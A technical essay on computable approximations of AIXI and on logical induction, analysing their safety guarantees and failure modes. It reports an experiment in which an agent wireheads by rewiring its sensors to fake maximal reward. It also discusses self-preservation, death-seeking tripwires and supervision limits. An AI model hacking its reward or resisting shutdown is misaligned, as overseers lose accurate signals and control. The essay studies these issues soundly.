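In another game, the robot and a partner each get a reward of 2 if they cooperate. The robot could get 3 by exploiting the partner, but working out how takes a long calculation, which heats the robot up. The partner can measure the robot's temperature and defects if it rises, in which case both get 1. A robot running AIXItl gets 1 because AIXItl can't suspend its search through a vast number of programs, so the robot heats up in every cycle.

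One objection is that the robot's wiring is at fault. If its output went to its program memory, it could write what the trader wants to see. But after the first rewrite the machine might no longer be AIXItl, in which case theorems about AIXItl would not apply to it. A more careful design would run in isolation each program that AIXItl writes, then restore AIXItl from a backup. This would allow temporary rewriting as long as nothing interfered with the backup.

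In the trading game, a much smaller program does better than AIXItl, which contradicts the claim that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within its limits. People can't rewrite their brains or stop them giving off heat either, but the claim compares AIXItl with other programs. Raising the limits wouldn't help, because AIXI would fail in the same way.

One natural repair is to have the agent predict its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse joint AIXI, which does this by applying the universal prior to the whole history, including actions. One of their examples is a very simple environment that returns whatever bit the agent has just output. AIXI's usual mixture gives this environment a fixed positive weight, so the probability it assigns to the correct observations never falls below that weight.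 For joint AIXI, there is a sequence of actions for which this probability shrinks to zero, and the agent never becomes permanently confident that the environment is copying it.

AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its class, so when the agent has to predict those actions, the usual assumption that the class contains the truth fails. But if the agent rescales its probabilities for each next symbol so that they sum to one, it still learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions are taken.

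Whether this works for random environments is an open question. Whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that mislead it is also unknown, so the theorem doesn't prove that it would behave badly in practice. Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, whose model class includes its own choices. This design comes from research on agents that model one another. It is limit-computable, but still has no bound on its computation.

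### Weaknesses of the ideal itself

More computing power also can't repair a bad prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct one for an agent with two actions and a lifetime of $m$ cycles. Their universal computer reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a list of the cycles in which to swap the two actions. All lists have equal weight, so neither action is better on average in any cycle. Every policy is therefore optimal, and what the agent does depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

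The prior that makes an agent expect zero reward for any departure from a fixed policy doesn't need a very strange computer either. If the agent is to follow the policy whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward, the computer that defines this prior can imitate a normal one with programs at most 7 bits longer. A rule that admits only computers that can imitate a normal one with only slightly longer programs would therefore admit this computer, and somebody would still have to choose which computer counts as normal.

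Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones, because for any policy, some environment gives full reward for following it and nothing for departing from it.

A designer might deliberately use a prior that predicts punishment for departing from a safe policy, to hold an agent to that policy. Capping the length of hypotheses could then remove the protection, because a hypothesis that predicts the punishment has to encode the policy as well as the world. If the world takes 90 bits, the policy takes 20 and the cap is 100, the hypothesis with the punishment needs about 110 bits and is excluded, leaving the agent with the 90-bit hypothesis that has no punishment.

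### What efficient universal prediction would require

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that any efficient method can match universal prediction, even if a better design than AIXItl might avoid the factor of $2^l$. Hutter discusses a message encrypted with RSA, which is secure only if factoring the product of two large primes is hard. A short program can find the factors by brute force, so AIXI needs very little data to learn to decrypt the message. AIXItl could also do this in theory, but its set-up would take impractically long.

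A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. If one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes, cryptographers can use them to build generators that stretch a short secret key into a long sequence of bits that no polynomial-time program can tell from coin flips. Suppose a generator and its key take 1,000 bits in total and output a million. A predictor that uses the universal prior makes at most 1,000 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining prior weight and the correct program starts with at least 2^-1000 of it. An efficient predictor without the key gets about half a million bits wrong.

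Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved a converse in 1990, showing that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can come close to universal prediction, on average, for data from any process that runs in polynomial time. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima built on this result in 2023 to construct efficient general-purpose learning algorithms under the same assumption. Efficient universal prediction of such data is therefore possible only if secure encryption doesn't exist.

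The same limit applies to guarantees that require an agent to foresee harm. Suppose the next bit from the generator determines which of two valves is safe to open, and the agent sees the bit only after choosing. The ideal predictor picks the wrong valve at most 1,000 times in a million, while an efficient one is wrong about half the time. A guarantee for a tractable agent must exclude worlds like this, for example by restricting the model class, as Monte Carlo AIXI does.

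## Sampling from a smaller set of models: Monte Carlo AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presented the first version of AIXI that could run usefully on an ordinary workstation. The agent, Monte Carlo AIXI, replaces both of the parts that make AIXI impossible to run. It uses a weighted set of small prediction trees instead of all programs, and it randomly samples possible futures instead of planning exhaustively. It chooses an action in seconds, whereas AIXItl would need billions of years.

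### Prediction trees in place of programs

The agent encodes its history as a string of bits. A prediction suffix tree forecasts the next bit from the last few. In one small tree, if the last bit was 1, the next is 1 with probability 0.1. If the last bit was 0, the tree branches again on the bit before it. The next bit is then 1 with probability 0.3 if that earlier bit was 1, and 0.5 if it was 0. The tree's three end points are called leaves.

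The agent learns the probability at each leaf by counting. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones there, it assigns probability $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$ to the next bit being a 1. For example, after three ones and no zeros, this probability is 0.875.

It starts with a prior over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$, because the right tree is unknown. A tree's weight is $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the length of a binary code for its shape. With a maximum depth of 3, the small tree above has a five-bit code and a weight of 1/32.

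There are about 210 billion tree shapes with a depth of at most 6, and Veness and colleagues mostly used a depth of 96. Context-tree weighting computes the exact weighted average over all the trees without listing them, because they share branches. At each node, it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to splitting further. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from the root, so the work per bit grows in proportion to the maximum depth $D$.

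The agent uses a separate set of trees for each of the $k$ bits in a percept (an observation and reward together). AIXI's formula weights each possible future by how probable AIXI's prior makes it. If Monte Carlo AIXI could still plan exhaustively, it would use the same formula with a different weight. For a whole sequence of percepts $x$, past and future, that follows the actions $a$, the two weights are

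$$W_{\text{AIXI}}(x;a)=\sum_{\rho}2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x\mid a)$$

$$W_{\text{trees}}(x;a)=\sum_{M}2^{-\Gamma(M_1)-\cdots-\Gamma(M_k)}\,P_M(x\mid a)$$

In the first, $\rho$ ranges over the environments in AIXI's class, and $K(\rho)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\rho$. In the second, $M$ consists of one tree for each bit, and $P_M$ is the probability that those trees assign to the percepts. Both priors favour simplicity, and only the model class differs.

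The smaller class gives the agent a short memory. In one test problem, each cycle takes 11 bits, so a depth of 96 covers fewer than nine cycles. In a version of Pacman, the same depth covers fewer than four. If a warning sign appeared 20 cycles before the danger, no tree in the class could connect the two, however much data the agent had.

### Sampled futures in place of full planning

To estimate the value of an action, the agent simulates possible futures with its own forecasts. It stores the results in a search tree whose branches alternate between actions and percepts. Each simulation follows the stored tree to its edge, adds a node, plays random actions up to the horizon of $m$ steps and then updates the average reward of every node it passed through. Within the tree, it picks the action $a$ after history $h$ that maximizes

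$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V$ is the average reward so far, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards, $T$ is the number of visits, and $C$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the values that full planning would give.

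During training, the agent ran 500 simulations per action, which is too few to reliably reveal rare disasters. If an action leads to disaster once in 1,000 times and all 500 simulations try it, there is a 61% chance that none of them includes the disaster. Even with perfect forecasts, the agent would treat the action as harmless in most of its decisions. Unlike AIXItl's estimates, sample averages can be too high, so they are subject to the optimizer's curse.

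### What the two theorems cover

The first main theorem (Theorem 2) concerns errors in value. It assumes that trees in the agent's class can express the true environment $\mu$, and it applies to any fixed policy over a lifetime of $b$ cycles:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}\big[(v_{\Upsilon}-v_{\mu})^2\big]\le 2H^3r_{\max}^2\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Gamma(M_j)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}|L_j|\,g\big(b/|L_j|\big)\Big]$$

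The left side contains the squared differences between the policy's value according to the agent's trees, $v_\Upsilon$, and its true value, $v_\mu$. On the right, $H$ is the longest planning horizon, $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward, $|L_j|$ is the number of leaves in the true tree for bit $j$, and $g(z)$ is $\tfrac12\log z+1$ when $z$ is at least 1. The total error therefore grows no faster than $\log b$, and the average error per cycle shrinks towards zero.

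Suppose the percept is a single bit that is also the reward, the true tree has two leaves and a three-bit code, and the agent looks four steps ahead. With logarithms to base 2, the bound is about 2,200 for a lifetime of 10,000 cycles and 3,100 for a million, so the average squared error is at most 0.22 over the shorter lifetime and 0.003 over the longer one. The guarantee therefore has a rate that can be checked. However, the largest possible error in a value here is 4, and a bound of 2,200 allows errors of that size in over 130 cycles. The theorem doesn't restrict when these errors occur, so they could all fall in the cycles that matter for safety.

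The second theorem (Theorem 3) shows that, in certain environments, an agent with a long enough life gets an average reward arbitrarily close to the best possible. The environment must be stationary, meaning that its rules never change, and the next percept must depend only on the last $n$ cycles and the current action. It must also be ergodic, which here means that some policy would bring about every possible stretch of $n$ cycles infinitely often.

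Veness and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from this theorem to their agent isn't completely rigorous. The theorem requires a countable set of models, but the counting rule at the leaves implicitly averages over a continuum of probabilities. They suggest that a finely spaced grid of probabilities would behave much the same, which seems reasonable. The difference in planning is a larger gap, because the theorem's agent plans exactly, to the end of its life, while the agent in the experiments planned 2 to 12 steps ahead. Its best scores took 250 to 25,000 simulations per action.

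For safety, the main problem is the assumption of ergodicity. In an ergodic environment, the agent can always recover from a mistake, so there are no traps. But a safety property is needed mostly because some mistakes are permanent. A theorem that assumes ergodicity can't show that an agent avoids traps, because it doesn't apply to environments that have them.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop the assumption and consider agents that are certain to eventually approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. If the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, then for any event, such an agent either causes it or becomes permanently unable to. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself.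 It still meets the usual definition of eventual optimality, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there.

The theorem about value errors doesn't require ergodicity, but it also doesn't show that the agent will avoid irreversible mistakes. A simple tree can represent a world where one mistake reduces the reward to 0 forever. An agent that made this mistake would soon predict its future rewards very accurately, so its value errors would be small.

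### Scores from 2010

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of Pacman. The agent did at least as well as two other learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem used in the comparison. The table gives the average reward per cycle after training, with random exploration switched off. The last column is for a simpler planner that averages simulation results for each first action without building a search tree.

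| Problem | Training cycles | Simulations per action | Monte Carlo AIXI | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
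| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These scores are optimal or close to it. In Pacman, which has about $10^{60}$ states, the agent learned to find food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. It is now mainly of interest as a worked example of approximation.

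### The Tiger problem and random exploration

In the Tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the gold's door and −100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. The game restarts after the agent opens a door.

Opening a door after listening once has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent listens twice and hears the same thing both times, the probability that it is right rises to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, or about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the door rises to about +6.7. A policy of listening until the agent has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, then opening the opposite door, averages about 1.08 per cycle. Monte Carlo AIXI's score of 1.12 over 5,000 cycles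 is about the same, allowing for chance.

When this policy opens a door, it still chooses the tiger's 3% of the time. In 5,000 cycles, it opens about 1,360 doors and meets the tiger about 41 times. That is acceptable if meeting the tiger loses the agent 100 points and the game restarts, but an agent facing a real tiger wouldn't survive long enough to earn the policy's average reward.

One remedy, a much larger penalty such as −1,000,000, changes which policy is best but also disrupts the search. The search divides every value by the range of possible rewards, so the difference between a reward of 10 and a reward of −1 becomes tiny compared with the bonus for rarely tried actions. The search then spreads its simulations almost evenly over good and bad plans. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) describes the same effect in agents whose designers overestimate the highest possible reward.

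Random exploration also makes training dangerous. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase its reward within its lifetime. Monte Carlo AIXI planned only five steps ahead in the Tiger problem, which left out most of the benefit of learning, so Veness and colleagues made it take random actions. They set the probability of a random action to 99% at the start and multiplied it by 0.9999 each cycle, which comes to about 9,100 random actions over 25,000 cycles. Two thirds of them would open a door, and half of those doors would have the tiger behind them, so the agent would open the tiger's door about 3,000 times.

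If the tiger is fatal, even a little random exploration is dangerous. Suppose the agent acts randomly 1% of the time. A random action opens a door with probability 2/3, and because the choice ignores everything the agent has heard, the tiger is behind that door with probability 1/2. The chance of death per step from exploration alone is therefore 0.01 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 300, and the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is $(1-1/300)^{1000}$, about 3.5%. To keep the total risk from exploration below 1%, the agent could take an average of only about 0.03 random actions over its lifetime, too few to learn anything from.

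Monte Carlo AIXI takes random steps to make up for its short planning horizon. This is a hazard the ideal agent doesn't have, so a proof that AIXI would avoid some irreversible action would not cover the random steps. The search also tries bad actions to find out about them, but only in simulation, where they do no harm.

Random exploration isn't a reliable way to learn in general. Cohen and colleagues note that if an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it may never learn about features of the world that appear only at exponentially growing intervals. They propose leaving exploration to a mentor instead.

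### Death and missing probability

Some of the programs in AIXI's prior eventually stop producing output. If these programs have a tenth of the weight, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept add up to only 0.9. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing tenth as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, since an agent that receives no percept can't act again. They prove that AIXI values death the same as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

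The range of rewards can therefore change what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the world ends before the reward arrives. If the rewards in successive steps count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes action 1 worth −2 and action 2 worth −1/3, so the agent chooses action 2, which will probably kill it. With ordinary probabilities, which sum to one, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the agent's choice.

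Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, since an agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

They also show that survival makes AIXI overconfident. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that one has a 10% chance of death per step and the other has none. After surviving 20 steps, AIXI gives the risky world a weight of about 11% and estimates its chance of dying in the next step at about 1%, even if the true chance is still 10%. No observation can correct this, because only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky world. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

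Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next and assuming the worst continuation. In their example, the worst continuation after action 2 is a reward of 1 at every step. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it whether or not anyone subtracts 3. They concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

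Context-tree weighting appears to remove this behaviour. Veness and colleagues do not discuss death, so this is an inference from their definitions. They require every environment model's probabilities to sum to one and prove that a mixture of such models has the same property. The probabilities of 0 and 1 at each leaf also sum to one. No probability is missing, so nothing represents death. They also shift all negative rewards upwards to encode them, and remark that this loses no generality. That is correct for their agent, but the same shift could turn a death-seeking AIXI into a self-preserving one.

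If this is right, results about AIXI's attitude to death don't apply to Monte Carlo AIXI, and a tripwire that relied on negative rewards would stop working. The approximation also doesn't make the agent sensibly indifferent to danger. AIXI's estimated chance of dying on its actual path shrinks to zero over time, while Monte Carlo AIXI's is zero from the first step, so it always expects another percept. It can learn to avoid or accept being switched off only if its percepts include something that represents this.

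### Experiments with small universal agents

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares several relatives of AIXI in a small maze, usually a 10 × 10 grid. One tile gave 100 points with probability 0.75 per cycle, and agents lost 1 point for each move and 10 for hitting a wall. They planned six steps ahead with 600 simulations per action. Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, a master's thesis on the same software, contains further experiments, two of which are directly about safety.

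In one of these, Aslanides added a tile that let the agent alter its own sensors so that every reward would read as about $10^{16}$. The agent searched the maze normally until the tile came within its six-step horizon, then went straight to it and ignored everything else. An observer who saw only the first part of the run could have concluded that the agent was not inclined to wirehead. But it behaved well only because the tile was beyond its horizon, and with a longer horizon it would have gone to the tile sooner.

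The other experiment tested a prior that predicts punishment for leaving a fixed policy, as in Leike and Hutter's theorem. The agent began in a corner, with a prior under which the neighbouring tiles were probably traps that carried a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting was only 1 per step, so the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run, although the maze contained no traps. In this experiment, the approximation preserved the ideal agent's behaviour.

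Aslanides and colleagues also tested agents that seek information instead of reward. Two of them sought observations to which their models assigned low probability, so they watched a tile that produced random noise indefinitely. A third sought changes in its own beliefs and ignored the noise because it learned nothing from watching it. This third agent explored an average of 77% of the maze with one model class and 99% with a less restrictive one.

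Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts as if it were true for a while and then picks again. In theory, it approaches optimal average performance in every computable environment, while AIXI may not. But this guarantee is about the limit, and it didn't predict which agent would do better in the maze with a short planning horizon. Thompson sampling did worse than the AIXI-like agent, and it didn't find the reward tile within the first 50 cycles in any of 50 runs. It often picked a hypothesis that put the reward more than six steps away, beyond the planner's horizon.

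The evidence from these experiments is limited. The thesis reports that the AIXI-like agent earned less reward with the less restrictive model class, but the joint paper reports that it earned more. In the thesis, two of the information seekers also collected more reward than the agent designed to maximize it, and Aslanides could not rule out a bug. Even an agent that knew the maze perfectly fell short of the best possible score, because the planner wasted simulations on plans such as going left, right and left again. When an implemented agent misbehaves, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is the theory, the planner or the code.

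### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which avoids the search over plans. It uses a second mixture, over policies, to predict its own future actions. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will behave as predicted afterwards. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

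Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that this convergence requires the agent's own policy to be among the policies it considers. As with joint AIXI, that is difficult to arrange, and the known solutions, such as the one behind reflective AIXI, are not tractable.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that Self-AIXI also has to explore enough to gather the right data. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls some assumptions in the original convergence proof unjustified. It proposes fixing this by having the agent take a random action with a fixed probability $\tau$ at each step, which makes it possible to prove that the agent eventually comes within a small amount of optimal.

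This version of the agent picks each action with probability at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions, however strong its evidence that one of them is fatal. With three actions and $\tau$ equal to 0.01, it explores at the same rate as in the fatal Tiger problem, where the chance of surviving 1,000 steps was about 3.5%. Because $\tau$ never shrinks, the chance of surviving forever is zero.

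## Weakening the standard for beliefs: logical induction

AIXItl and Monte Carlo AIXI do as much of an ideal calculation as they can. Logical induction instead weakens the standard that a reasoner's beliefs must meet.

The old standard comes from a betting argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti published in the 1930s. Suppose someone who gives a statement a probability of 0.7 will buy or sell, for 0.70, a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that loses that person money whatever happens, like the bets on the plan that was 0.9 likely to be safe and 0.3 likely not to be. Only people whose probabilities obey the laws of probability are immune to every Dutch book.

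Savage's example of the remote digit of π showed that those laws leave no room for uncertainty about logic. Anyone who gives "the digit is a 7" a probability of 0.10 is certain to lose money to a bookmaker who has computed the digit. To be safe from every such bookmaker, a reasoner would have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs.

### Limiting the bookmaker

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps the bets but limits who can place them. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of theorems every day. By day $n$, it might have listed every statement with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement, and traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader is a program that writes its orders for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, and its orders can depend on the prices so far.

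To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every world that the listed theorems have not yet ruled out, where a world is an assignment of true or false to each statement. A trader with orders $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ exploits the prices if the set

$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ not ruled out by day }n\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. Here $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ is the value of the holdings, including cash, in world $\mathbb{W}$. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

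Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 0.50 and its proof appears on day 10. A trader buys one share every day. After nine days, it has spent 4.50 and might lose all of it. From day 10 onwards, every share is certain to pay 1, so the trader gains 0.50 a day forever. It exploits the prices without ever risking more than 4.50.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Ten shares of one statement at 0.20 and ten of another at 0.30 cost 5 in total. If the prover then shows that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares are together worth at least 10, even if nobody ever finds out which.

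The criterion rules out only unlimited profit. A reasoner may still be a logical inductor even if a trader makes a million from its mistakes and then stops.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It has three parts.

1. **A list of traders.** The algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced valid orders by then, it makes no trade. Every polynomial-time trader is somewhere on this list. Only the first $n$ traders are active on day $n$.
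2. **Budgets.** For each trader, the algorithm makes versions with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down their orders so that none can lose more than its budget. It then combines them all into one large trader, the trading firm, in which trader $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$. The firm can lose at most 2 in total. Without budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could hide another's unlimited profits.
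3. **Prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's orders for day $n$ can gain at most $2^{-n}$ in any world.

Such prices exist because a trader's orders have to change continuously as prices change. A rule can raise the price of each statement by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, while keeping the price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it can't make a profit.

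For example, suppose two traders trade shares in one statement at price $p$. The first trader orders $3(0.2-p)$ shares and the second orders $0.9-p$, where a negative order is a sale. If neither reaches a budget limit, their total weights are 1/2 and 1/4. At a price of 0.30, the first trader's weighted order is to sell 0.15 shares and the second's is to buy 0.15. These orders cancel, so the price is 0.30.

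The firm's total gain is always less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. If any polynomial-time trader exploited the prices, its contribution to the firm's gain would grow without limit, and so would the firm's total gain. Therefore, no polynomial-time trader can exploit the prices.

### A remote digit of π

On day $n$, a trader has enough time to compute the $n$th digit of π, so the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" has to approach 0 or 1, whichever is correct. For the price to approach 0.10, the digit has to be much further along. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit at position $A(n,n)$, where $A$ is the Ackermann function. For $n$ from 1 to 3, the position is 3, 7 and 61, and for 4 it is too long to write down. The digits have to be this remote because traders can also use the prices, which take far more than polynomial time to calculate and might contain information about easier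 digits.

Assume that a tenth of these remote digits are sevens, and that no fast method, even one that uses the prices, can pick out a group of them with a different proportion. Suppose the price on day $n$ of "digit $A(n,n)$ is a 7" is below 0.08 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one such day, wait until the prover had settled that digit, and then buy another. About a tenth of its shares would pay 1, so it would gain an average of at least 0.02 per share, and it would never hold more than one unsettled share. Its profit would grow without limit. If the price were above 0.12 on infinitely many days, a trader could make the same profit by selling. The argument works for any gap, however small, so the price approaches 0.10. Each statement's price moves to 0 or 1 later, when the prover settles it.

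This trader might have to wait longer than the age of the universe between purchases, and the prices can be wrong throughout without violating the criterion.

### Why one criterion gives many properties

Most of the other proofs similarly show that if the prices lacked some property, a fast program could detect the failure and repeatedly make money from it.

| Property | Example of a failure | How a trader profits |
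|---|---|---|
| Convergence: each price settles down | A price keeps moving between 0.40 and 0.60 | Buys at 0.40, sells at 0.60 and repeats |
| Coherence in the limit: the final prices obey the laws of probability | A and B can't both be true and have prices of 0.30 and 0.40, but "A or B" has a price of 0.60 | Buys "A or B" and sells A and B, for a gain of 0.10 each time |
| Calibration: statements priced at 0.80 are true 80% of the time | Only 70% of them are true | Sells them, for an average gain of 0.10 |
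| No predictable changes in price | A type of statement predictably rises from 0.30 to 0.50 within a month | Buys now and sells in a month |

Bad calibration over a test period doesn't show that a reasoner has violated the logical induction criterion. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the statements in a block are true if a certain remote digit is even, and false otherwise. A good reasoner who can't predict the digits assigns each statement a probability of 0.50. If the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the statements so far have been true. If the next block, of 10,000, is false, that share falls to 10% or less. In such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the frequency of truth returns close to the assigned probability infinitely often.

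The theorem on self-trust extends the last row of the table. Roughly, it states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\ \gtrsim\ p$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". A logical inductor might give a statement a probability of 0.30 today. But on the assumption that it will later give the statement more than 0.95, it already gives it about 0.95 or more.

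Self-trust causes problems for systems that rely only on proof, as it did for AIXItl under Leike's prior. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns to be nearly certain that a search for a contradiction in arithmetic will find nothing within any computable number of steps. The probability it assigns to there being no contradiction at all stays strictly between 0 and 1.

Some statements about the reasoner itself are paradoxical, such as "the price of this statement on day $n$ will be below 0.80". Traders want to buy this statement if its price is below 0.80, because it is then true, and sell it otherwise, because it is then false. Their orders change continuously with the price, so at some price very close to 0.80 they do neither, and the price on day $n$ approaches 0.80 as $n$ grows. Complete self-trust would be a mistake here, since the statement is certainly false if its price is 0.80 or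 more. The self-trust theorem avoids this problem by using a slightly blurred threshold.

Self-trust concerns an agent's beliefs, not its goals. An agent whose goals were going to change could have reason to stop its later self from acting, even if it rightly expected that later self to be better informed.

### No useful limit on early errors

All these properties describe behavior in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are replaced on any finite number of days. It could therefore assign probability 0 to every statement about danger for the first billion days. If a safety mechanism relies on those probabilities, the criterion gives no assurance that the mechanism will work during that time.

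No algorithm can calculate in general how long errors will last, either. Suppose one could take any statement and any threshold below 1, such as 0.99, and name a day after which the statement's price will stay above the threshold if the statement is a theorem. It could then determine whether any given statement is a theorem, which no algorithm can do for arithmetic. It would search for a proof while checking whether the price is ever below a threshold after the day named for it. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a statement that isn't a theorem settles below 1.

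For the specific algorithm above, one can calculate a limit on each trader's profit, but it is far too large to be useful. The firm gains less than 1 in total and its other members lose at most 2, so trader $k$ with budget $b$ can gain at most $3\times 2^{k+b}$. For trader 10 with a budget of 5, that is 98,304. If this trader gained 0.02 per share, it could profit from wrong prices on almost five million shares before reaching the limit. An interesting trader would be much further down the list. For example, a 100-bit program could be around number $2^{100}$, making the exponent about $10^{30}$. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their weights for simplicity, and better weights would lower the limit.

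A logical inductor's total error can't always be finite either, because of how exploitation is defined. Suppose an ideal reasoner knows every theorem from the start and prices each one at 1. A trader sells one new theorem every day, choosing theorems whose proofs will appear much later. It can't lose, because it receives 1 for a share that pays at most 1. In some worlds not yet ruled out, all the unproved theorems it has sold are false, so its profit in those worlds grows without limit. Strictly speaking, the ideal reasoner therefore fails the new criterion, even though the trader's profit on each theorem is zero once the theorem is proved.

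The same trader exploits any prices that approach 1 too quickly on these theorems. If the price on day $n$ falls short of 1 by $1/n^2$, the shortfalls have a finite sum, which limits the trader's risk. Shortfalls of $1/n$ have an infinite sum, so this argument does not apply to them. The total error of AIXI's forecasts is bounded in any computable world. A safety argument that adds up small errors over an agent's whole life could therefore rely on AIXI's bound, but not on a logical inductor's prices for such theorems.

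*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also lacks a usable estimate of how much computation a task needs and an upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do. An upper limit would be valuable for safety, because showing that a system can't find a flaw in its supervision requires knowing what the system can't work out.

The algorithm is too slow to use directly. Suppose the firm trades in 100 statements and the algorithm tries prices in steps of 0.01. There are about $10^{200}$ lists of prices to try, and up to $10^{30}$ worlds to check for each list. A better search method might help, but finding fixed points is hard in general, for reasons closely related to why finding a Nash equilibrium is hard.

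### A brute-force algorithm for a new standard

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy has pointed out that logical induction and Solomonoff's method of prediction both have computable and uncomputable versions, so the common contrast between them, that only logical induction is computable, is misleading. Limiting the complexity of the programs makes Solomonoff's method computable, and removing the limit on the traders makes logical induction uncomputable. Both methods work through a list of every program of some kind, so the logical induction algorithm is as much a brute-force search as AIXItl is.

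The logical induction criterion is new, and so is the role it gives to programs. In Solomonoff's method, each program has to predict everything the reasoner will observe. In logical induction, the programs are traders. A trader takes the combined prices of the whole market as input and needs to correct only one kind of mistake. For example, if the prices of a statement and its negation add up to 0.8, a trader can buy both without knowing what the statement means.

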